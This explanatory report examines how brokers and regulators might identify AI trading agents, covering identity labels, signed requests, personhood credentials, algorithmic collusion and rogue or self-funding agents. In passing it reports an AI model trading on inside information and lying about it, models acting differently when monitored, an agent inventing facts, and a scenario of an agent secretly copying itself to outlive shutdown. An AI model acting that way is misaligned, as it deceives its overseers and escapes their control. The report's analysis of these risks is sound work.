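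Random repeat challenges make it less convenient for an operator to hand a session over to an agent. Suppose an agent places 60 orders a month, including 18 while its operator is asleep, and the broker challenges 5 per cent of all orders at random. The chance that at least one of the night orders triggers a challenge is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60 per cent, in one month and 94 per cent over three. An unanswered challenge would be a useful clue that an agent is trading, although people also leave their screens. The operator could avoid this by letting the agent trade only while the operator is awake.

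The broker could also compare behaviour before and after the challenge. If a customer types the answers by hand and then fills in an order form all at once, an agent may have taken over. Challenging every order would make relay much harder, but a person who responds before each trade is in effect approving it, and Robinhood's default setting already requires that approval.

*aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes the opposite kind of test, which admits only AI agents by setting tasks that people can't finish in the time allowed. It can't expose an agent posing as a human, because the agent can fail on purpose. A broker could use it to check that a customer who registers an AI agent has one, but the customer could have the agent pass the test and then trade by hand.

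## Labels, registration and proof of identity

A market can require participants to declare who or what is trading and then check their answers, instead of inferring it. Three systems attempt this: exchanges record algorithm identifiers with orders, web agents sign their requests with secret keys, and people can hold credentials that prove they are human without giving their names.

### Algorithm identifiers on orders

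In the European Union, exchanges must record which "person or computer algorithm" within a member firm made the investment decision behind each order, and which was responsible for execution. They must also record the firm that sent the order and the client it was acting for. These requirements come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 24.6.2016* (2016), a technical standard that accompanies MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets.

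*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* distinguishes investment-decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order-execution algorithms, which carry out a decision already made. If a fund manager decides to buy 50,000 shares and a program splits up the order, the entry for the investment decision identifies the manager and the entry for execution identifies the program.

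Exchanges must keep these records for five years and show them to regulators on request, but counterparties have no access to them. The two entries also cover only people and algorithms within the member firm. If a retail customer's agent chooses a trade, the record can identify the customer but does not show that the customer used an agent. An algorithm's identifier also does not show whether the algorithm is an AI or a short script.

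India's rules go further because they cover retail customers' own programs. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the market regulator SEBI, requires a customer's software to connect to the broker with its own key, from a fixed IP address that the broker has approved. The broker then attaches an identifier issued by the exchange to every algorithmic order. If an algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use a "kill switch" to stop all orders with that identifier. The rules were due to start in August 2025, but SEBI (2025) later gave brokers until 1 April 2026 to comply in full.

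SEBI also separates "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and replicate, from "black box" ones. A company that provides a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the algorithm, and register it again whenever its logic changes. A language-model agent would presumably be a black box, but so would a simple script whose author kept it secret. It is unclear whether a developer's update to the model or a customer's change to the prompt would count as a change in logic.

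At the National Stock Exchange (NSE), customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they send more than 10 orders per second (Tiwari, *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August*, 2025). Slower programs get a standard tag (NSE, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2025). An agent that places 60 orders a month therefore has the same tag as many other slow programs, and the exchange can't use the tag to identify which one sent an order.

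The label also depends on how an order reaches the broker. Under NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025), a 0, 2 or 4 as the thirteenth digit of an order's identification code marks the order as algorithmic. Orders from a customer's own software always get one of these digits, while orders from the manual entry form on a broker's website or app never do. An order will therefore appear as "non-algorithmic" if an AI agent fills in the form, and as "algorithmic" if a person places it by pressing a button in a home-made program.

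Since August 2025, NSE has rejected any order whose thirteenth digit and algorithm identifier don't match (*Pre-Trade risk controls*, 2025). This catches careless labelling, but an order that is wrong in both places will pass. Because compulsory labels can be wrong in this way, SEBI also requires brokers to detect fast automated orders themselves.

### How a web agent signs its requests

The User-Agent header gives the name of the browser or agent that sends it, but any program can copy it. A digital signature is much harder to fake because creating one requires a private key, which the company that runs the agent keeps secret. The company publishes a matching public key, which others can use to check signatures but not to create them.

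According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, ChatGPT's cloud browser sends a signature and the address chatgpt.com with each request. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches OpenAI's public keys from that address and checks the signature. The software developer Simon Willison published an example in which the User-Agent identified the browser as Chrome but the signature pointed to chatgpt.com. The signature was valid for an hour.

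*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, requires an agent's signature to cover at least the website's address, the key's location and an expiry time. Anyone who obtained a request with only these parts signed could reuse the signature for a different page on the same site until it expired. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page's address, but that does not protect the contents of a form. A broker that wanted proof that an agent had ordered 10 shares, not 1,000, would also have to require it to sign a digest of the order.

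A valid signature proves that somebody with OpenAI's key signed the request. Meunier and Major warn that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The draft doesn't stop an operator from abandoning one web address and starting again at another, because it is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

The signature doesn't prove that an AI is making the decisions either. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a program can use a person's password. Keys can also be copied, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that copies are cryptographically identical. India's fixed IP address requirement gives some protection against this, since a thief with a copied key would also need to connect from the customer's approved address.

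*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents also declare which user they represent and what they intend to do. A broker could check whom an agent represents if the customer had given the agent a signed token, but would have to take its stated intention on trust. An agent that had departed from its instructions might still declare its original task.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

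*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential for people instead of agents. The credential certifies that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. The proposal relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

To get a credential, a person visits the issuer or shows a document, such as a passport, that once required a visit. The credential then stays on the person's phone. When a trading site asks for it, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site also receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person uses the site, so it can refuse to open a second account or keep out a trader it has banned. Two sites can't match their pseudonyms to find out that they share a customer, even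 with the issuer's help.

Adler and colleagues would allow several issuers, so that no single issuer could control who gets online. This would loosen the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts.

A regulated broker already knows its customers' names, so it would gain little from this credential. The credential would be more useful on a site such as Polymarket, where one person can trade from any number of wallets. It would also make demand harder to fake in an online auction, where a seller may invent rival bidders to push up the price.

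Like a challenge test, the credential can't prevent a relay. Adler and colleagues expect sites with no limit on accounts to attract "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then hand them to AI agents. Expiry dates and repeated checks would make this less convenient. A limit on accounts would be more effective, because an operator who wanted a thousand accounts would have to find hundreds of people willing to lend or sell their credentials. The limit would hardly hinder someone who wanted to run one agent on one account.

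Holders could also delegate openly to an agent, which could then show that it acts for a real person. The site could suspend that person's credential if the agent caused harm. To detect secret delegation, Adler and colleagues rely on behavioural clues, such as an account that is active at all hours.

Adler and colleagues mention early versions of such credentials, including British Columbia's Person Credential, the EU's digital identity wallets and Worldcoin, a private project now called World. Some governments restricted Worldcoin's data collection but later lifted some of the restrictions. There seem to be no published figures on how often holders let an agent use any of these credentials.

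### Most agents don't identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the documentation of 30 AI agents. It found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six used browser names like Chrome's, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Similarly, Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports newer traffic data in which 97.7 per cent of legitimate agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 had no verified identity. Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, produced the figure and decided which sessions were legitimate. Because the figure counts sessions rather than products, a popular agent has a large effect on it. Sessions from Meta's personal agent Muse, which appears to websites as Chrome, rose more than thirtyfold in September. If Meta began signing Muse's requests, the percentage could fall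 sharply.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect more disclosure. Adler and colleagues cite the "unraveling result", in which trustworthy parties disclose because they benefit from it, until silence becomes suspicious. This hasn't happened yet. Even if malicious agents never identify themselves, silence has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.977, or 1.02, so it barely changes the odds that an agent is malicious. If 90 per cent of legitimate sessions had a verified identity, the ratio would be 10.

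Honest agents may not identify themselves because websites penalise those that do. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray sent requests to 4,705 popular sites under different names, changing nothing else (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Sites that served a Chrome browser refused 21 per cent of requests made under the name of ChatGPT's page-fetching program, compared with 5.7 per cent for an unknown bot and 0.5 per cent for Firefox. Between 61 and 69 per cent of the refusals under AI names disappeared when the same software used Chrome's name.

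The sites may have had good reason to refuse, because the requests labelled as ChatGPT's came from the researchers. Chen and colleagues therefore used Anthropic's real fetcher, which sites can recognise by its published IP addresses, to request 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation, and it retrieved 77 per cent of them. Proof of identity seems to remove much of the penalty, at least for one well-known company reading public pages. A small developer without recognised addresses would still do better by posing as Chrome, though signatures could change that if websites accepted them.

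### Bots with an agent's name, and an agent with a browser's

Websites often admit well-known agents, so attackers have reason to use their names. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes a case from Cequence, a company that sells bot detection. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them came from ordinary bots trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page, and every attempt failed.

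If the real agent signed all its requests, the marketplace could have rejected any visitor that used its name without a valid signature. That would have stopped the impersonation, but the attackers could have switched to identifying themselves as the Chrome browser.

In the other case, a real agent posed as a desktop browser on a telephone company's websites. It signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. When a new version of the browser came out, customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of the agent's traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98 per cent in 48 hours. One operator was evidently updating a fleet of browsers. A broker could look for the same sudden switch, but only across a group of sessions, since a single customer might well update on the first day.

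Financial firms report similar impersonation. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a survey by Fingerprint, which sells device identification, of 300 leaders in American financial services. Seventy-nine per cent said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. Although 95 per cent were confident they could tell real assistants from impostors, only 45 per cent reported detecting and dealing with impostors in real time. The survey records what executives believe they caught, so it can't show how many impostors they missed.

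### Do labels make hidden agents easier to find?

One objection to labels is that only honest operators will use them. A common reply is that labels still let a broker set the declared agents aside and search the remaining accounts. How much this helps depends on how common agents are.

Suppose a broker has a million accounts, and 1,000 belong to agents whose operators hide them. All other agents are declared. The broker uses the detector from the earlier example, with 95 per cent sensitivity and a 3 per cent false-positive rate.

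| | 10,000 agents in total | 300,000 agents in total |
|---|---|---|
| Flags if nobody declares | 39,200 | 306,000 |
| Flags after removing declared agents | 30,650 | 21,950 |
| Hidden agents among the flags | 950 | 950 |
| Share of flags that are hidden agents, without labels | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of flags that are hidden agents, with labels | 3.1% | 4.3% |

Labels do little to reduce false alarms when agents are rare, because most false alarms then come from people. If agents are common, labels make each flag about fourteen times as likely to point to a hidden agent. The reply is therefore weak for a broker with as few agent accounts as Robinhood has today, but it will become stronger if agents become more common.

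Even then, about 96 per cent of the flags would be wrong. The example assumes that hidden agents are as easy to detect as declared ones. If mimicry halved the detector's sensitivity, only about 2 per cent of the flags in the second column would be correct. The broker would still have to watch the declared agents, because a truthful label doesn't stop an agent from disobeying its operator.

A duty to declare also helps with enforcement, because a broker that discovers an undeclared agent can act on the broken rule without first proving that the trades did any harm. Without the duty, the broker would have learned only that a customer uses software.

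### Who should have to tell whom

Compulsory disclosure can expose trading strategies and personal information as well as the use of an agent. In India, companies that provide algorithms must run them on the broker's servers, so the broker hosts strategies that their owners may want to keep secret. SEBI told exchanges to develop protections such as confidentiality clauses and encrypted submissions. A label could also suggest that a customer is blind, for instance, if most people who use that agent do so because they are blind.

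Personhood credentials keep names private, but some people may be unable to get them. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and a government might withhold credentials from its critics. Issuers could also gain power by choosing which sites may use their credentials. Adler and colleagues respond that without such credentials, sites may demand full identification, which would be worse for privacy.

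Others object that people should be free to use an agent. A customer who works during market hours, or can't use a mouse, may depend on one, and people have long been able to ask a human broker to trade for them. In the Fingerprint survey, 40 per cent of respondents said their main fear was losing customers by blocking legitimate assistants. OpenAI, which benefits from the access, asks websites to allow its cloud browser at sign-in and checkout.

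A customer can be allowed to use an agent and still be required to tell the broker about it. The broker holds the customer's money, has to stop a faulty program, and may need to know whom to call. The case for telling counterparties is weaker, since traders on an anonymous exchange don't learn one another's names, and some might exploit an agent they knew to be slow or predictable. European and Indian rules already broadly follow this division by collecting identifiers for exchanges, brokers and regulators.

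Brokers would probably get more honest declarations if they promised to let declared agents trade. A broker that bans agents, or freezes accounts as soon as customers mention one, gives customers a reason to lie. A declaration rule would also have to define what customers must declare. An agent that trades on its own overnight is an easy case, but a customer who approves each trade an agent proposes could honestly say either that an agent is trading or that it isn't.

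## What hidden AI traders mean for market integrity

If a seller pushes up a share price with false orders, the buyer loses the same amount whether the seller is a person or a program. Hiding that the seller is a program adds to the harm only if someone, such as another trader, a broker or an investigator, would have acted differently had they known.

### How people trade when they expect machines

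Traders may change their behaviour just because they believe machines are present. To separate the effect of that belief from the effect of the machines themselves, Farjam and Kirchkamp told some people that an algorithm might be trading when none was.

The experiment took place in Germany in 2014 with 216 men, mostly students. In each market, six traders bought and sold shares for 15 rounds. Each share paid an average dividend of 24 units of experimental money per round and nothing after the last round, so its fundamental value started at 360 and fell by 24 each round.

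| Markets | Who traded | What the participants heard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | People only | Only people are trading |
| 12 | People only | An algorithm may be trading |
| 12 | People and an algorithm | An algorithm may be trading |

The researchers included markets with a real algorithm only so that the statement "an algorithm may be trading" would be true. They compared the two kinds of human-only market. All participants had first seen a word cloud showing how earlier participants expected an algorithm to trade.

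Bubbles were smaller when people thought an algorithm might be present. The analysis put the odds that there was a difference, of any size, at 20,000 to 1. Those odds may be too high, because the comparison rests on 24 markets and the statistical model made little allowance for bubbles of different sizes within the same group. There was weaker evidence that prices fluctuated less (odds of 6.6 to 1) and that people traded faster (3.4 to 1).

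A slight suspicion seems to have been enough to change how people traded. Of the 72 people who were told an algorithm might be present but traded in markets without one, only 13 thought there had been one when asked after two rounds of the whole experiment. Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that people may get less excited when they trade with machines. Another possibility is that people expect machines to trade rationally, and so doubt that they can sell an overpriced share to someone more foolish. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

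Jacob-Leal and Hanaki (2024), in *Algorithmic trading, what if it is just an illusion?*, also used human-only markets but described two kinds of algorithm, spoofers, which place orders to mislead others and then withdraw them, and market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell. When people expected spoofers, prices did not reach the fundamental value as easily at first. When they expected algorithms, especially market makers, their first price forecasts were further from that value.

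The effect of expecting to trade with machines depends on what people think the machines will do. Farjam and Kirchkamp suggested that regulators could reduce bubbles by reminding people that they share the market with algorithms. The later results make that advice look riskier, since a reminder could make prices worse if it makes people think of spoofers. Regulators wouldn't need a detector to issue a general reminder, because they wouldn't have to identify which traders are machines.

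### How programs can learn to collude

Collusion normally means a secret agreement to limit competition. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which trading programs earned collusive profits without any agreement.

In the main version, two programs act as speculators with access to an asset's true value. They trade with a market maker, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but have no information about the asset's value. When the asset is worth more than usual, both programs can profit by buying. But buying raises the price, so each program's purchases reduce the other's profit.

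Suppose a share usually worth $100 is now worth $112, and each share the two programs buy raises the price by $1. Both programs pay the final price.

| First program buys | Second program buys | Price | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 shares | 4 shares | $108 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 shares | 3 shares | $106 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 shares | 3 shares | $107 | $20 | $15 |

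The two programs earn the most in total if each buys three. But if one buys three, the other can earn an extra $2 by buying four, and if both buy four, they are back to $16 each. A human cartel would need some way to stop its members from cheating.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation. A situation consisted of the last round's price, the last round's value and the current value. With 31 prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 entries. A program usually chose the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random, less and less often as time went on. After each round it updated the entry it had just used:

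new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

This rule doesn't refer to the other program, and the two programs exchanged no messages. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions of each experiment and found that the programs could collude in two different ways.

When there was little noise trading and many investors without information, the programs learned a price trigger. Each program can tell from the last price roughly how much the other bought. If the price is about $106, both continue to buy three. If it is clearly higher, both buy more for a couple of rounds, which lowers both programs' profits. In the example, a program that buys four gains $2 once and then loses $2 in each of the next two rounds. As the program tries different orders, its table comes to include these later losses, and it stops buying four.

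Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding unexpected noise orders to the market after the programs finished learning. When the extra orders were about 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order size, the programs didn't react. When they were between 2.5 and 15 per cent, the programs traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount each time, and somewhat more aggressively in the round after. When the researchers removed the last price from the information the programs received, the extra profit from collusion fell to zero.

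With the price trigger, profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. That is a large gain, given that even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5 per cent more than the competitive level, as in the example, where profit rises from $16 to $18.

When there was a lot of noise trading, or few investors without information, the programs learned to hold back for another reason. Suppose random buying adds $10 to the price. Each program loses $24 if both bought four shares, but only $12 if both bought three. After a large loss, a program lowers its estimate of the larger order's profit and stops choosing that order, so the estimate never recovers. After a lucky gain, it keeps choosing the order until the estimate falls back to a realistic level. Large orders therefore tend to drop out, and both programs end up trading as cautiously as a cartel would. Dou and colleagues call this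 "artificial stupidity". These programs didn't react to the added noise orders.

Both kinds of collusion hurt other traders. The price reflects the programs' information more slowly, so it is a less accurate guide to the asset's value. In the example, a collusive price of $106 is further from the true value of $112 than a competitive price of $108.

How often this would happen on a real exchange is uncertain. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on stable strategies. At one round a second, day and night, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years. A firm could run those rounds much faster in its own simulation, but its program would then have learned to trade with simulated rivals rather than the ones it meets on the exchange.

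The programs in the main experiments were also identical, which makes collusion easier. Dou and colleagues argue that firms might keep using similar, basic programs, because a better one would provoke rivals to improve theirs until nobody made much money. That seems doubtful for trading firms, which spend heavily to get ahead of one another.

### Programs that plan ahead

In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* presented newer research on AI speculators that plan ahead by estimating how today's trades will affect later prices. These programs could manipulate trend followers, investors who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

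Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $105. Several programs buy at once and push the price to $108. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, taking it to $112. The programs then sell to them, and the price falls back to $105. The same method works in reverse after bad news.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles that make creating a bubble harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. Once the price reaches $112, each program would gain by selling before the others, so the plan tends to fail when it matters most. And if the bubble never grows large, the programs can't effectively punish one that didn't help create it. In simulations, the programs still learned to coordinate by using a more elaborate version of the price trigger. With enough trend following, they created bubbles and profited from them, which made prices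 much less stable.

Some of the victims could be other AI agents. The language models that Ouyang and Sui tested expected recent price movements to continue, much as trend followers do. Nobody seems to have put these models in a market with planning programs, but such programs might exploit an agent that buys whatever has just gone up.

### Collusion with no messages to find

An investigator who suspects two human traders of collusion looks for messages between them or other evidence of intent. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that regulators have required such evidence because people would struggle to sustain collusion without communicating. Learning programs may be able to collude without communicating, so an investigator could read all of their operators' messages and find no sign of it. Goldstein concludes that the rules may need to change for markets with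 AI traders.

This is probably the strongest case for wanting to know which traders are machines. Two people who trade cautiously and have never communicated are probably just cautious, but if two learning programs do the same, an investigator could obtain copies and repeat the tests that Dou and colleagues ran, adding an unexpected price change to see whether the programs punish it. The investigator would first need to know that a program controls the account. The test would also miss programs that hold back because of "artificial stupidity", since those programs don't react to price changes.

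Goldstein also notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't measure algorithmic collusion in real markets and rely on simulations instead. Goldstein considers this less of a problem than it is for experiments on people, because a program can't tell a laboratory from a real market. That may be true of Q-learning, but Brunnermeier (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that some language models have behaved differently in controlled tests when they detected signs of monitoring. Even a program that behaves the same everywhere may get different results in a real market, which has more participants and changes constantly.

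Language-model traders may also be worse at colluding. *Ex Machina* (2026) compared Q-learning programs with language models as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. The Q-learning programs coordinated well, but the language models formed differing beliefs about what would happen, which weakened their coordination. Withdrawing from a fund is quite different from speculating, but the result is a reason not to assume that every AI trader would behave like those in the collusion experiments.

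Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. The objection is persuasive for "artificial stupidity", where each program has become too cautious and doesn't respond to the other. It is less persuasive for the price trigger, where the programs punish a rival for taking more, as members of a cartel would. Even if Brown is right about the word, other traders still get worse prices, and regulators still have to decide whether to act.

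### Rules for machines or rules for conduct

One approach is to regulate AI traders even when they break no rules against misconduct. They can operate thousands of accounts at once, and copies of the same model may all respond to an event in the same way. If 10,000 customers used agents built on one model, and all the agents sold after the same announcement, the price could collapse. A rule against misconduct would not help, because every sale was legal, but a limit set in advance on how much of the market one model may control could reduce the damage.

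Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, has a more fundamental worry that AI agents may learn to predict people while people can't understand the agents, even in principle, because the agents represent the world differently. For an extreme scenario, Brunnermeier therefore recommends dividing financial markets into segments so that a human market remains as a fallback, and doubts that emergency stops alone would be enough. But Brunnermeier expects AI's benefits to outweigh its risks.

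If a market reserved for people screened a million applicants with the detector from the earlier example, it would turn away 29,700 people and admit 500 agents. More agents would get in if they imitated people, or if their operators passed the entry test for them.

The alternative is to regulate what traders do. Spoofing harms the people it misleads whether a person or a program places the orders. A ban on spoofing applies to AI agents even if nobody has identified them as AI, and it does not restrict agents that trade honestly.

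A simulation from October 2026 weakly supports this approach. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three types of AI trader, each with a different reward, on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies.

| Type of trader | Extra reward or penalty | Hours with losses above 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Rational trader | Penalty for volatile returns and frequent trading | Moderately frequent |
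| Manipulator | Bonus for frequent trading | Least frequent, but longest-lasting |
| Herd-follower | Bonus for following recent price trends | Most frequent, but brief |

All three were AI traders that learned by the same methods, so an "AI" label would not have distinguished between them. The rational traders also had the most volatile returns, at least when they traded, so a simple limit on volatility would have penalised them most. Aldridge and colleagues conclude that rules should target particular behaviour, such as herding and manipulation.

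However, these results come from a single training run of each version, and the researchers compared them by eye. On two of the three cryptocurrencies, one version of the rational trader learned to hold nothing. The traders also learned separately and their trades had no effect on prices, so the "manipulator" could not manipulate anyone. Its losses show how its own money fared, not how it affected the market. The simulation shows that AI traders with different goals can behave very differently, but not which ones a regulator should stop.

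Conduct rules also need a way to detect misconduct. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) tested compliance controls for trading agents and found that fixed rules miss some manipulation.

Another difficulty is that the American legal definition of spoofing requires intent. Suppose an operator asks an agent only to make money, and the agent learns by trial and error that it profits when it places large orders and then withdraws them. The operator never intended to mislead anyone, and it isn't clear that the agent intended anything in the legal sense. Regulators could ban the pattern regardless of intent, but the ban could also affect honest market makers, who cancel many orders as prices change. An investigator would probably need the operator's instructions and the agent's records to decide such a case, and would first have to know that an agent was involved.

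Rules about conduct therefore seem better suited to harm that one account can cause alone, whoever controls it. Identity information is more useful when many accounts cause harm together, as in collusion or a mass sale. Regulators could collect that information without giving AI traders different rights. Wallets that Bitquery classed as machine-run accounted for more than a quarter of the money traded on Polymarket. Restricting all of them, without evidence that any particular wallet had done harm, could greatly shrink the market.

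### Customers who are too consistent

Brokers have a financial reason to care which customers are machines. Many retail brokers sell contracts for difference, which are bets on a price, and often take the other side of the bet themselves. If customers can reliably exploit the broker, for instance by trading when its quotes lag behind the market, the broker loses money.

Koltsova (2026), in *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial*, reports that brokers have started to see the same timing, trade size and reaction to prices in accounts with no apparent connection. An agent with a sound strategy looks much like a disciplined human customer, and a well-designed one avoids traditional warning signs such as erratic trading. Koltsova argues that brokers can see the shared pattern only by comparing accounts. Koltsova, who works in marketing, gives no figures on how many such accounts belong to agents.

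A broker that assumes its customers trade independently could underestimate its risk if many of them use the same AI agent. Suppose 100 customers each bet $1,000 on whether a price will rise or fall. If they choose independently, with equal chances of either, their bets mostly cancel out, and the broker's net exposure is typically about $10,000. If they all use the same agent and it makes the same choice for everyone, the exposure is $100,000, ten times as much.

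A broker can add up its customers' bets without knowing whether machines placed them. A hundred customers who follow the same newsletter would create the same exposure as a hundred who use the same AI agent. Knowing that customers share an agent mainly helps the broker anticipate that exposure before they have all placed their bets.

Koltsova recommends treating a "too consistent" account as a warning sign, and mentions that a dealer might respond by changing the customer's prices or how the broker carries out orders. A person who always trades the same amount at the same time, as many investment guides advise, could then get worse terms. It would be fairer for the broker to act on a specific problem, such as repeated trades against out-of-date quotes, and to respond the same way to every customer who causes it.

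### Who is responsible for an agent's trades

In the United States, the clearest statements come from FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers. Its annual oversight report in December 2025 discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time. According to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA reiterated that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and that firms remain responsible for compliance when they use generative AI. A broker therefore can't excuse an improper trade by saying its AI chose it.

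The section on agents in FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to record an agent's actions and decisions, monitor its access to systems and data, and restrict what it can do, and where to require human oversight. These are suggestions rather than detailed requirements, and they assume that the firm knows it has an agent. If an employee secretly lets an agent place orders from an ordinary trading account, the firm is still responsible for supervising the account but may have none of these controls.

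FINRA followed this with observations on 27 January 2026. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes trade execution agents, which analyse the market, devise strategies and place trades with varying amounts of human oversight. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists the risks FINRA identified, including that an agent might act beyond its intended scope and authority. But FINRA (2026) stated that its observations neither created new legal requirements nor relieved firms of existing ones. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that there were no formal rule changes yet, and that FINRA was asking firms about their experience with agents.

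These statements apply most clearly to a firm that uses an agent in its own business. If a broker's agent buys $1 million of shares when its limit was $100,000, the broker is responsible for supervising it, even if nobody at the firm authorised the trade. They give less guidance on a customer who connects an agent to a retail account. The Robinhood example showed that it is still unclear who would be liable for a costly mistake in that case.

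Knowing who is responsible for an agent also doesn't settle whether the agent did anything wrong. Suppose two firms' programs learn to collude by watching prices. Each firm must answer for its own program, but the firms made no agreement, and each can truthfully say it told its program only to make a profit. Unless the law changes in the way Goldstein suggests, a regulator might have no offence to charge them with, even if it knows which firms to question.

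## How to search for an agent acting without permission

When a firm's agent buys more shares than its limit allows, the exchange receives an ordinary order from an ordinary account, because the limit is in the firm's instructions and not in the order. An account's records may contain signs of automation, which help to find bots, but finding a rogue agent requires knowing whether it had permission, and trades don't record that.

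*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test by Apollo Research in which a model managed trades under heavy pressure to perform. The model traded on inside information and gave false legal justifications when questioned. On a real exchange, its purchase would have looked like any other purchase made shortly before good news.

Rogue agents are presumably also rare, so even a very accurate detector would flag mostly innocent accounts, as in the earlier example where only 1 flag in 100 was right.

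### Agents that stray and agents with no operator

An agent can stray from its instructions while its operator is still able to stop it, as in the earlier example of the customer's agent that bought shares in a tiny company. Searching for such an agent means comparing its trades with its instructions. A broker's software can check every order against numerical limits set by the customer, such as $200 a week, but not against an instruction like "buy whatever looks cheap".

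Where the instructions are vague, somebody has to read the agent's logs. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that researchers asked to publish an iPhone app. It invented a phone number instead of asking them for the real one, and nobody noticed until they analysed the logs.

Operators may also stop paying attention. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues to expect cases where "AI just did things, and humans allowed them to do that". If a customer has approved fifty trades outside the original limits without reading them, it is hard to say whether the next one lacks permission.

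An agent that pays for its own computing and has no operator controlling it poses a different problem. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for everything and can end the agent by stopping the program. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs, but the company that hosts it can still shut it down. At the third, it starts copies of itself on other companies' servers. At the fourth, it also changes its own strategies and code when conditions change.

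In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, partly because agents struggled to earn enough to cover their running costs. They expected this obstacle to shrink as models became more efficient and computing became cheaper. They also pointed out that an agent could earn enough from one narrow kind of task.

A self-sovereign agent may be acting with permission. Someone might give it a cryptocurrency wallet, tell it to make money by trading, and leave it unsupervised. It becomes rogue if it does something that person never authorised. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking income may discover that illegal work pays better.

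An agent can also move from one situation to the other. If a bank's trading agent secretly copies itself to a rented server and pays the rent from its own profits, the copy can keep running after the bank switches off the original.

### Following the money and the computing

An agent without a sponsor has to pay its bills. Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

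Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens, or fragments of text, a day for about $75. That is roughly $27,000 a year. An agent with $10,000 to trade would need an annual return of about 270 per cent to cover this cost alone, while one with $1 million would need 2.7 per cent. Ordinary trading profits therefore can't cover the costs of a busy agent with a small account for long.

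An agent that writes little and trades rarely might earn enough to cover its computing costs. At $15 per million tokens, an agent that writes 50,000 tokens and places two orders a day would spend about 75 cents a day, which a 2.7 per cent annual return on $10,000 could cover. Looking for large computing bills would miss this agent, which is also the kind that looks most human in the trading records.

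The income can come from sources other than trading. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

| What the agent needs | Trace it may leave | Who can see it | Lawful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Trading profits, fees for work, sales of a new token | Broker, exchange or customer; everyone on a public blockchain | Any trader or freelancer |
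| Computing | Regular payments for servers | Cloud company and payment company | A developer renting a server |
| A model | Frequent calls to a model provider | Provider and network operator | Any app that uses AI |
| Accounts | New registrations, perhaps in a borrowed name | Each company that opens one | A customer who changes brokers |
| Copies | The same software starting on new servers | Cloud companies; partly visible in public internet records | A business that is growing |

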